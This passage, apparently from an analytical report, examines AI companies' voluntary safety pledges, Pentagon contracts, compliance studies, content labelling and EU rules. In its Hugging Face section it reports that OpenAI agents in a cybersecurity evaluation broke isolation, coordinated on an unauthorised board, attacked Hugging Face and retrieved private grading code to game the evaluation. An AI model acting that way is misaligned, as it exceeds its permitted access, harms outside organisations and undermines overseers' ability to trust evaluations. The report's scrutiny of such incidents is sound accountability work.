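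Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes Google as saying it was proud to be one of many companies supporting national security. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* cites a Bloomberg report that the company withdrew in February from a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Google apparently still distinguishes between building a weapon and selling a general-purpose model to people who use weapons. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) notes that the military uses classified networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting, which makes that distinction hard to maintain there.

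It is unclear whether Google DeepMind has broken the 2018 pledge. A researcher there told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run on a drone. Later models might be small and fast enough, and the lab would have trouble finding out what the military did with them.

Anthropic's refusal might have achieved more if others had joined it. The Pentagon could replace Claude because rivals offered substitutes. By September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to them, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, although a joint refusal by competitors might have raised antitrust questions.

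Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to organise wider resistance and resigned when that failed. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits and oversight, but policy staff did not reply until Google had signed. He persuaded Dean to support Anthropic in a court brief but doubts that Dean used his influence to stop Google's own deal. He says that Stuart Russell, another signatory of the 2018 pledge, called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket" at a conference but never issued the public statement he had agreed to make. Turner acknowledges that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

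### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers against it. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. Her order still allows the Pentagon to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law was meant for suppliers who might commit sabotage or steal data, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

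Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

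Victory would not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude again, and it would leave in place a presidential memo from June. Constantin describes the memo as requiring suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on. A company that signs a military contract therefore has few practical ways to enforce its limits afterwards.

### The strike at Minab

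On the first day of the war in Iran, before the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, a strike on a girls' school in Minab reportedly killed about 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, writes that the Washington Post reported a link between Claude and the strike. When Bloomberg asked Amodei about it, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

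The reported link does not establish that Claude chose the school or that an error by Claude contributed to the deaths. Either way, Amodei's answer means that Anthropic's limits would have allowed Claude to help choose the target. Sabina Nong, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that a mistake by Claude would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because they restrict types of use and not outcomes. Expert reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". The institute is not a neutral observer, since it has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years.

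Limits on types of use are practical because a company can write them into a contract before it supplies anything, whereas no supplier can guarantee that an army will never hit the wrong building. But requiring a human decision is a weak safeguard if an officer has only seconds to check the software's recommendation. A company that cared about outcomes could ask for records of its model's recommendations, an investigation whenever civilians died, and the right to suspend service after a serious error. The military would then have to share secret information with the company, and the June memo would probably prevent the company from suspending service on its own authority.

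Google's original exclusion came closer to covering a case like Minab, because it included technology that directly facilitates injury.

| Promise or contract | Fully autonomous weapons | AI that suggests targets to a human | Mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's principles, 2018 | Excluded | Probably excluded if that is its main use | Excluded if it violates international norms |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Excluded | Allowed | Not covered |
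| Anthropic's limits, 2026 | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded for Americans |
| Google's Pentagon contract, 2026 | Discouraged, with no veto | Allowed if lawful | Discouraged within the US, with no veto |

Google's broader promise covered more of the harm that worried its staff, but it also meant giving up more business, and Google abandoned it before the Pentagon made any public threat. Anthropic kept its narrower limits under much heavier pressure. Narrow promises may be easier to keep because companies lose less business by making them and can defend them more easily in public, though two companies with different leaders are not enough to establish this.

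### Staff pressure and government pressure

Google's staff got their way in 2018 but not in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists its staff had used to organise. The 2026 letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, compared with several thousand in 2018.

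The government's behaviour had changed as well. Google could leave Maven and lose little more than the contract, but by April 2026 it had seen the Pentagon try to blacklist a company that refused its terms. This makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from staff having less influence. Protests by OpenAI's staff and customers still won a promise to renegotiate, but did not stop the deal.

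Voluntary inspectors in the nuclear industry got much of their power from a regulator that could close plants, but for military AI the government was the customer and wanted the voluntary limits removed. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to the Pentagon's ultimatum by calling on lawmakers to put the limits into law. Two months later, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so a European company that refused such work would also have to rely on its contract.

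## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

The US government has also obtained voluntary safety pledges from leading AI developers, under Joe Biden in July 2023 and under Donald Trump in September 2026. Researchers have already measured how well companies complied with the 2023 pledge. The 2026 pledge is shorter, and its first deadlines fall at the end of December 2026.

### What companies promised in 2023

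Seven companies signed the first pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, which brought the total to 16.

The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so the companies promised nothing about products they were already selling. A company that never caught up with GPT-4 would also have had no commitments to meet. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

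The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but the commitments remained in place.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each quoted directly from the pledge. They then checked what all 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The table gives the average share of items the companies satisfied.

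| Commitment | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous behaviour, with help from outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
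| Research AI's risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer | 3 | 35% |

### How well they complied

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 items (83%), and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues reported an overall average of 52% in the October 2025 conference proceedings and 53% in their preprint.

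The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, meaning they had published no evidence that they were keeping this promise. One table in the preprint is inconsistent with the text and gives Palantir full marks, which would leave ten companies on zero and raise the average to 23%.

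Companies have some reason to keep their security measures secret, but Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company satisfied each of the three items, so the others could probably say more without much risk. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

Companies scored well when disclosure also helped them sell products. For example, all 16 companies described what their models could do. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. They were also the only two that tested for every type of risk the pledge listed, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The 92% score for labelling AI-generated content is mostly due to companies with no image or audio models, which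 passed automatically.

Companies sometimes judged their own compliance more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Meta counted its public reports about its models as information sharing. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws, without saying whether it covered AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done about each of its commitments.

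A company could also meet a commitment in a way that did little for safety. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the pledge, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman notes that bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. He thought the commitment was worded so vaguely that these programmes arguably complied anyway. He also said OpenAI's bounty excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for bounties, either because it had broadened the programme by then or because they accepted weaker evidence.

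OpenAI's full marks for testing are also less impressive than they look. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Wang and colleagues did not consider press reports in their scoring. OpenAI could also say that it had kept its promise, because the pledge set no minimum length for testing and did not require a company to delay a release if it ran out of time.

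MIT Technology Review had earlier reached similar conclusions by asking the first seven signatories what they had done, six of which replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, its investigation found good evidence of testing, labelling and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting or rewards for outsiders.

### Why early signatories scored higher

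The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5%. The first group had about two months more before the cut-off, but the second still had 15 months. Wang and colleagues think the more likely reason for the gap is that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The leading developers already employed people to test models and write reports about them.

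Six of the seven companies that signed in July had the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, about the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. This suggests that the type of company mattered more than the date it signed. However, Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, which may also have lowered its score.

None of this shows that the pledge raised any company's score. Wang and colleagues did not score the companies on their conduct before July 2023, so there is no baseline. Their search also went back to January 2023, so some of the work they credited may predate the pledge. For example, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. A company that simply continued such testing would have earned points for it.

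The study also has no comparison group, since all 16 companies had signed. Researchers could still use archived web pages to score companies that had not signed, such as Mistral in France, and compare both groups before and after the pledge.

### Did the same promises suit every company?

One objection to these scores is that the 16 companies do very different work. Scale AI mainly prepares data that others use to train models, and Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models. A promise to protect model weights means little for a company that has few of them, so a score of zero may be the fault of whoever asked the company to make that promise.

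Wang and colleagues largely agree. They think such promises could become relevant later, if a company starts training its own models, but they doubt that one list can suit every company. They recommend tailoring commitments to each company or to its role in producing AI. The White House did this in a 2024 pledge against sexual images made or shared without consent, in which Meta and Microsoft took on different duties because they run different kinds of platforms.

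The objection explains only some of the low scores. Cohere and Inflection trained their own large language models but scored zero on protecting weights. Meta's zero is harder to judge, because Meta let anyone download its Llama models and so had less to protect. But the commitment covered unreleased weights, and Meta had those too.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The pledge also asked companies to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Within a week of signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

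The Forum is probably the clearest new institution to come out of the pledge. But the timing suggests that the companies planned the two together, so it is hard to know whether the White House prompted the Forum or wrote down an existing plan. Either way, rival developers gained a regular place to discuss safety. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

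This could ease the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described, because a company that learns about a weakness from a rival can fix its own model before anyone exploits it. It is less useful for showing outsiders whether members behave well. Unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, the Forum does not inspect or grade its members, and outsiders cannot see most of what members tell each other.

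Members of the Forum averaged 74% on Wang and colleagues' scale, compared with 39% for the other ten signatories. Most members earned a point for sharing risk information because they belonged to the Forum, but that was one item out of 30 and explains at most about three percentage points of the 35-point gap. The larger reason is probably selection again. The founders were already among the developers with the most safety staff, and an association of frontier developers was always likely to attract such companies.

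All 16 companies earned the more general point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Joining was an easy way to satisfy the wording, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the consortium gave the government non-public information about risks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that can carry out a series of actions by itself, such as running programs or using websites. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.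 They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

According to OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July. They changed settings in the evaluation and retrieved private code for grading it. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and has since faced lawsuits over it.

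Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, an article for a privacy professionals' association, describes a New York Times report based on OpenAI's emails. The newspaper found that staff had raised concerns about the security of OpenAI's models months before the break-in, without success. Executives had asked for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks. This resembles the earlier account of GPT-4o, although both accounts depend on what insiders chose to reveal.

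OpenAI had scored higher than any other signatory of the 2023 pledge, so the break-in casts doubt on whether the scores identify safe companies. However, it did not clearly breach the pledge, which dealt mostly with what companies should do before releasing a model to the public. The pledge encouraged companies to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but included no specific promise to keep the model contained during those tests. It covered the theft of a model from the laboratory, but not a model attacking other organisations from inside it.

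### The Joint Commitment of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump met AI executives at the White House, and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball traces the push for new safety measures to the Hugging Face break-in. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. They agreed to four things:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, so that it does not hack into other systems
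- an internal team with enough authority to make the controls work
- independent audits by outsiders
- an independent committee of the board to review the company's progress.

The 2026 list is much narrower than the 2023 list. It contains nothing on bias, climate change or public understanding of AI, and every item concerns how a company controls its models or how someone checks those controls. The narrower list suits its signatories better, and a data-labelling firm is not expected to act like a frontier developer.

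Only five of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge signed the 2026 one, and xAI was the only new signatory. The most notable absentees are Microsoft and Amazon, which signed in 2023, belong to the Frontier Model Forum and develop their own models. No Chinese developer took part in either pledge. A pledge about models that escape control could still be useful without every company, but a model that escaped from a non-signatory would do just as much damage.

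The White House announced no means of enforcing the agreement. Duball quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding" and praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Trump also named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misused AI, but that is a different problem from companies neglecting their own controls. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump used the same occasion to support a rapid expansion of data centres.

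The threat of regulation was stronger in 2023 than in 2026. Biden presented the first pledge as a step towards rules, and three months later he issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and Congress has not agreed on any. A company that ignored the 2026 pledge would therefore have less reason to fear a law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public currently bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

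The executives were more optimistic. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia told reporters that innovation and safety did not conflict, though the reports of rushed testing at OpenAI suggest that they sometimes do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for slower development, said that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion.

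### Do the deadlines bind anyone?

The September text included no dates. The AI policy task force that Trump created, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to rapid progress in AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks including cyberattacks, biological threats and the control of models.

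On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed a timetable. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

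| | 2023 pledge | 2026 pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven at first, 16 in the end | Six |
| Commitments | Eight, on subjects from cyberattacks to climate change | Four, on controlling models and checking the controls |
| Role for outsiders | Test major new models and report weaknesses | Audit the company's controls |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Penalties | None | None |

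No report of the meeting supports calling these dates binding. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says that companies "will aim" to hold the board review by the end of January. It uses firmer language for the internal standards, saying the signatories "committed" to having them in place, but this is still a promise. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that describes "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". The deadlines are official because the government announced them, and missing one carries no stated penalty. Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary.

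The government has some informal power over the companies. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the task force would do to a company that did not comply. The administration has used its buying power against one AI developer, Anthropic, but it did so because the company insisted on keeping its safety limits.

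Consumer law might help a little, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could get into trouble, but one that openly missed the date would not be deceiving anyone.

Even without penalties, the dates are an improvement on 2023, because journalists can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor and who it is. The 2023 promise to empower safety teams was harder to check.

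The content of the steps is weaker than the timetable. A company can announce a roadmap without starting on it. It writes its own minimum standards, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The published steps also do not specify which models and records an auditor may see, or whether the public will learn the results. An AI auditor who only confirmed that a company had a safety team and written controls might make as little difference as Responsible Care's auditors made to pollution.

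### Does outside testing lead to action?

An auditor is useful only if the company acts on what the auditor finds. Outside researchers have tested frontier models for years. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, is the most thorough study of how companies responded.

Casper and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, many of them reassuring or too general to require a reply from any particular company. The researchers kept 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might count as safety hazards under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

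They found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented for 154 of the 179 (86%). To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to state publicly that the finding was the reason for it.

This is a strict test, and a company that reports no response may still have acted. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model helps with a dangerous request in 30 of 100 attempts. The developer retrains the model, and the number falls to two. If the next model card mentions only "improved safeguards", without crediting the evaluator, the study would record no response.

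Companies have several reasons to stay quiet about a repair. A detailed description might help attackers find similar weaknesses, and lawyers may advise against admitting that a product was unsafe. A developer may already have been working on the problem and see no reason to credit an outsider. Or the company may have replaced the model before the report appeared, which would have made fixing the old one pointless.

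The sample may also leave out some of the best cases. Evaluators often test models under private agreements before release. If an evaluator reports a serious flaw and the developer fixes it immediately, the public may never hear about the flaw or the fix. The published findings could therefore overrepresent problems that companies were slow to address.

INPO would do badly on the same measure, because its reports were confidential and outsiders could find almost no public responses to them. But INPO checked the repairs itself, and a regulator backed it. Most AI evaluators have no comparable right to demand a plan or to test again.

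The result would be reassuring only if companies had fixed many of the problems without saying so. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 significant findings, or 43% of the total, would still have led to no fix. The study cannot show what the real share is. A researcher could estimate it better by repeating the original tests on later versions of the same models, though an improvement might come from general progress rather than from the finding.

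Governments did not make up for the companies' lack of response. Casper and colleagues found documented cases of policymakers using 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for giving evaluators access, requiring companies to respond, and checking that fixes work.

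The 3 December timetable gives each company a date for hiring an auditor but no deadline for responding to the auditor's findings.

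## Labels on AI-generated content

Companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images. Outsiders can test this promise without the companies' help. For example, a journalist can make a video with an AI tool, post it on a social network and see whether a label appears. In this section, a "mark" is a signal in a file that software can read, and a "label" is the notice a viewer sees.

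### Two ways to mark a file

One method attaches a record to the file. In 2021 six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing a standard for such records, called Content Credentials, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees. The record is metadata, information stored alongside the picture or sound, and it can name the camera, editing software or AI system that produced the file. The tool that creates the record also adds a digital signature, a code calculated with a secret key, which stops matching if anyone changes the record. In a letter published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, OpenAI concedes that people can remove the record, though they cannot easily fake or alter it.

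The other method, watermarking, hides the mark in the content. SynthID, which Google launched in August 2023, changes an image in ways that people cannot see but a detector can find. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the mark remains detectable after sharing and a range of alterations. But nobody can check for it without the right detector. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for public detectors from 13 AI companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

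A text watermark slightly changes the model's choice of words. In a simplified, invented example, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two equal groups, and the model picks from one group 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 200-word passage would contain about 100 words from that group if a person wrote it and 120 if the model did. Chance typically moves the count by about seven, so 120 would be fairly strong evidence that the model wrote the passage. In a 20-word passage, the expected counts are 10 and 12, and chance moves them by about two, so a detector could not distinguish the model's text from a person's.

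Whichever method a company uses, viewers see an automatic label only if three steps work. The AI tool must mark the file, the platform must keep the mark or read it before discarding it, and the platform must then display a label. If each step worked 80% of the time, only about half of AI-generated posts would get a label (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### Who adopted the standard

Large technology companies joined C2PA quickly. Google joined its steering committee in February 2024, C2PA (2024) announced that May that OpenAI had joined, and Meta joined in September. TikTok began reading Content Credentials in May 2024 and joined the steering committee in July 2026. Twitter was a member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. By February 2026, C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with working applications of the standard.

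Use of SynthID also grew. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, up from 10 billion items of all kinds a year earlier. OpenAI, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs had also adopted it.

The White House pledge did not produce either method. C2PA was two years old when companies signed, and Google announced SynthID five weeks later, which is too soon to have developed it in response. The pledge may still have sped up adoption, since Google, OpenAI and Meta all joined C2PA within 14 months of signing.

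### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, weeks after a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire, technology companies made a second promise about AI-generated content. Twenty signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, including Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, according to Interface (2024). The number later rose to 27. PBS observed at the time that the accord's vague, non-binding commitments had probably helped to attract such a varied group.

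The signatories made eight commitments. They promised to develop tools such as watermarks and metadata, assess their models for election risks, detect deceptive election content, and respond to it, for instance by labelling it. They also promised to share methods with each other, publish their policies, work with outside experts and educate the public. Good Morning America gives the accord's full title as the "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections". The period the accord covered had therefore ended by February 2025, when the Brennan Center published its assessment, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025).

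Signatories had three chances to report what they had done. In May 2024 Senator Mark Warner wrote to them, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's own website that September. In December the Brennan Center asked all 27 for more, and 12 replied. One of the other 15, TrueMedia, closed down two days before the deadline. The published correspondence includes no reply from Meta. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were the only six signatories to report all three times.

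Companies that responded covered 66.4% of the eight commitments on average. Some of their answers contained little that anyone could check. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe what those teams did. Google gave details, such as a €25 million contribution to media literacy and fact-checking.

Like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledge, these ratings measure what companies reported more than what they did. The Brennan Center accepted every company claim as true, and the accord gave outsiders no right to audit the companies. According to the Center's methods appendix, 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report.

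TikTok wrote in its letter that its investment in detecting and labelling AI content had "paid off", because it had found more than 97% of the videos it removed under its integrity rules before anyone reported them. That percentage leaves out every video TikTok failed to remove and doesn't measure labelling, so it doesn't show whether the investment worked.

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. The accord may have helped, but so may many other factors, including a lack of serious attempts. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the main American candidates in the month before the vote, but does not say how many were meant to deceive.

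### What happened when journalists posted marked files

In October 2025 the Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real. YouTube's disclosure was in a description that viewers had to click to see, and it called the clip "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so viewers could not check the video's origin.

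Indicator ran a much larger test that autumn, posting 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Of the AI videos, TikTok labelled only those made with its own tool. Indicator also found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the results and told Indicator that labelling would improve over time.

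Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved.

| Platform | Connection to C2PA in March 2026 | Share of AI posts labelled |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Owner (Microsoft) on the steering committee | 67% |
| Pinterest | Had said it would use the standard to label images | 67% |
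| YouTube | Owner (Google) on the steering committee | About 50% |
| TikTok | General member | About 33% |
| Instagram | Owner (Meta) on the steering committee | 14% (15 of 105) |

Committee membership was a poor predictor of how well a platform labelled AI-generated content. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, so their failures must have involved files from Google or Meta. Indicator found that Meta did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to files from its meta.ai service. If so, other platforms had none to read in those files. Results also varied with the device used for uploading.

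The successes are some of the best evidence that a shared framework has changed what companies do. LinkedIn could recognise an OpenAI file automatically because both companies used the same format, and neither could have arranged that alone. The improvement between October and March is harder to interpret, because Indicator used a different mix of files each time and because labelling laws were approaching.

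Both audits also tested an easier case than platforms face in practice, because the testers used well-known tools whose makers had promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark. The Star (2025) reported that December that platforms relied largely on creators to disclose other AI content. It describes a TikTok video with no AI label in which a voice that sounded like Donald Trump's berated his Cabinet. The video drew more than three million views within days.

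### Why membership spread faster than labels

A company can join C2PA and get credit for it without showing users any labels. Membership also gives it a say in a standard that regulators may later adopt. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main proponents, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

Displaying labels has drawbacks that joining a shared framework does not. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. Platforms earn money from engagement, so honest labels may reduce their income. Labels can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press release written by a person could acquire an AI mark because someone used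 Claude to tidy or translate it. A photographer who made a small edit with AI might object to a label suggesting that the whole picture was fake. Meta has argued that too many labels would risk "overwhelming people".

Coordination is another obstacle. Platforms gain little from reading marks until most AI tools add them, and toolmakers have less reason to add marks that no platform displays. A common standard is a sensible response to this collective action problem.

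But the need for coordination cannot explain Meta's results. Meta makes the AI tool, owns Instagram and sits on the C2PA committee, so it could have fixed all three steps for its own content without waiting for anyone. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded from Indicator's first audit that disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI acknowledged that there might be real technical barriers, but wanted companies to specify them so that others could help.

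### The European Union's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turned part of the promise into law. Companies that provide generative AI systems must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Legislators changed the compliance dates in July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems that went on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, and older systems had until 2 December 2026. Cobalt, another law firm, says providers do not have to mark content that was already in circulation before August.

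Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have had to disclose this since 2 August, with no grace period. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A provider that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, common technical standards for marking are still unfinished, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

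A voluntary code describes one way to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories combine signed metadata with invisible marks, so that one can survive if the other is lost. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the section on marking. Amazon, TikTok and xAI were not on the list, but the legal duty applies to providers whether or not they sign.

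The clearest change so far is in text, which the White House promise on sound and images did not cover. Anthropic announced that it would watermark text from new Claude models, and gave the EU rules as its reason. It is doing so worldwide, so a European law has changed the text users get in countries with no such rule. Some users complained that watermarking would make Claude's writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

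The EU AI Act does less about whether platforms show labels, the step that failed most visibly in the Washington Post's test. According to the European Commission, the duties fall on those who provide AI systems and those who use them to make content, which leaves out a social network that only hosts someone else's video. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so many of those who post deepfakes have no duty to label them. California went further in October 2025 with a law that requires large platforms to clearly display any available information about a file's AI origins.

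Platforms have started to change their practices, though not necessarily because of the EU. In November 2026, X was testing automatic detection and labelling of AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). On 2 December, the day the duty began to apply to older systems, Hutchinson reported that Instagram was putting more responsibility on creators to label their own AI images and videos (2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). This does little to address the files Instagram missed in March, many of which it could have labelled automatically if Meta's own tools had marked them.

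## The Seoul commitments to publish safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because the frameworks had to be published, outsiders could count the companies that kept this promise without relying on the companies' own accounts.

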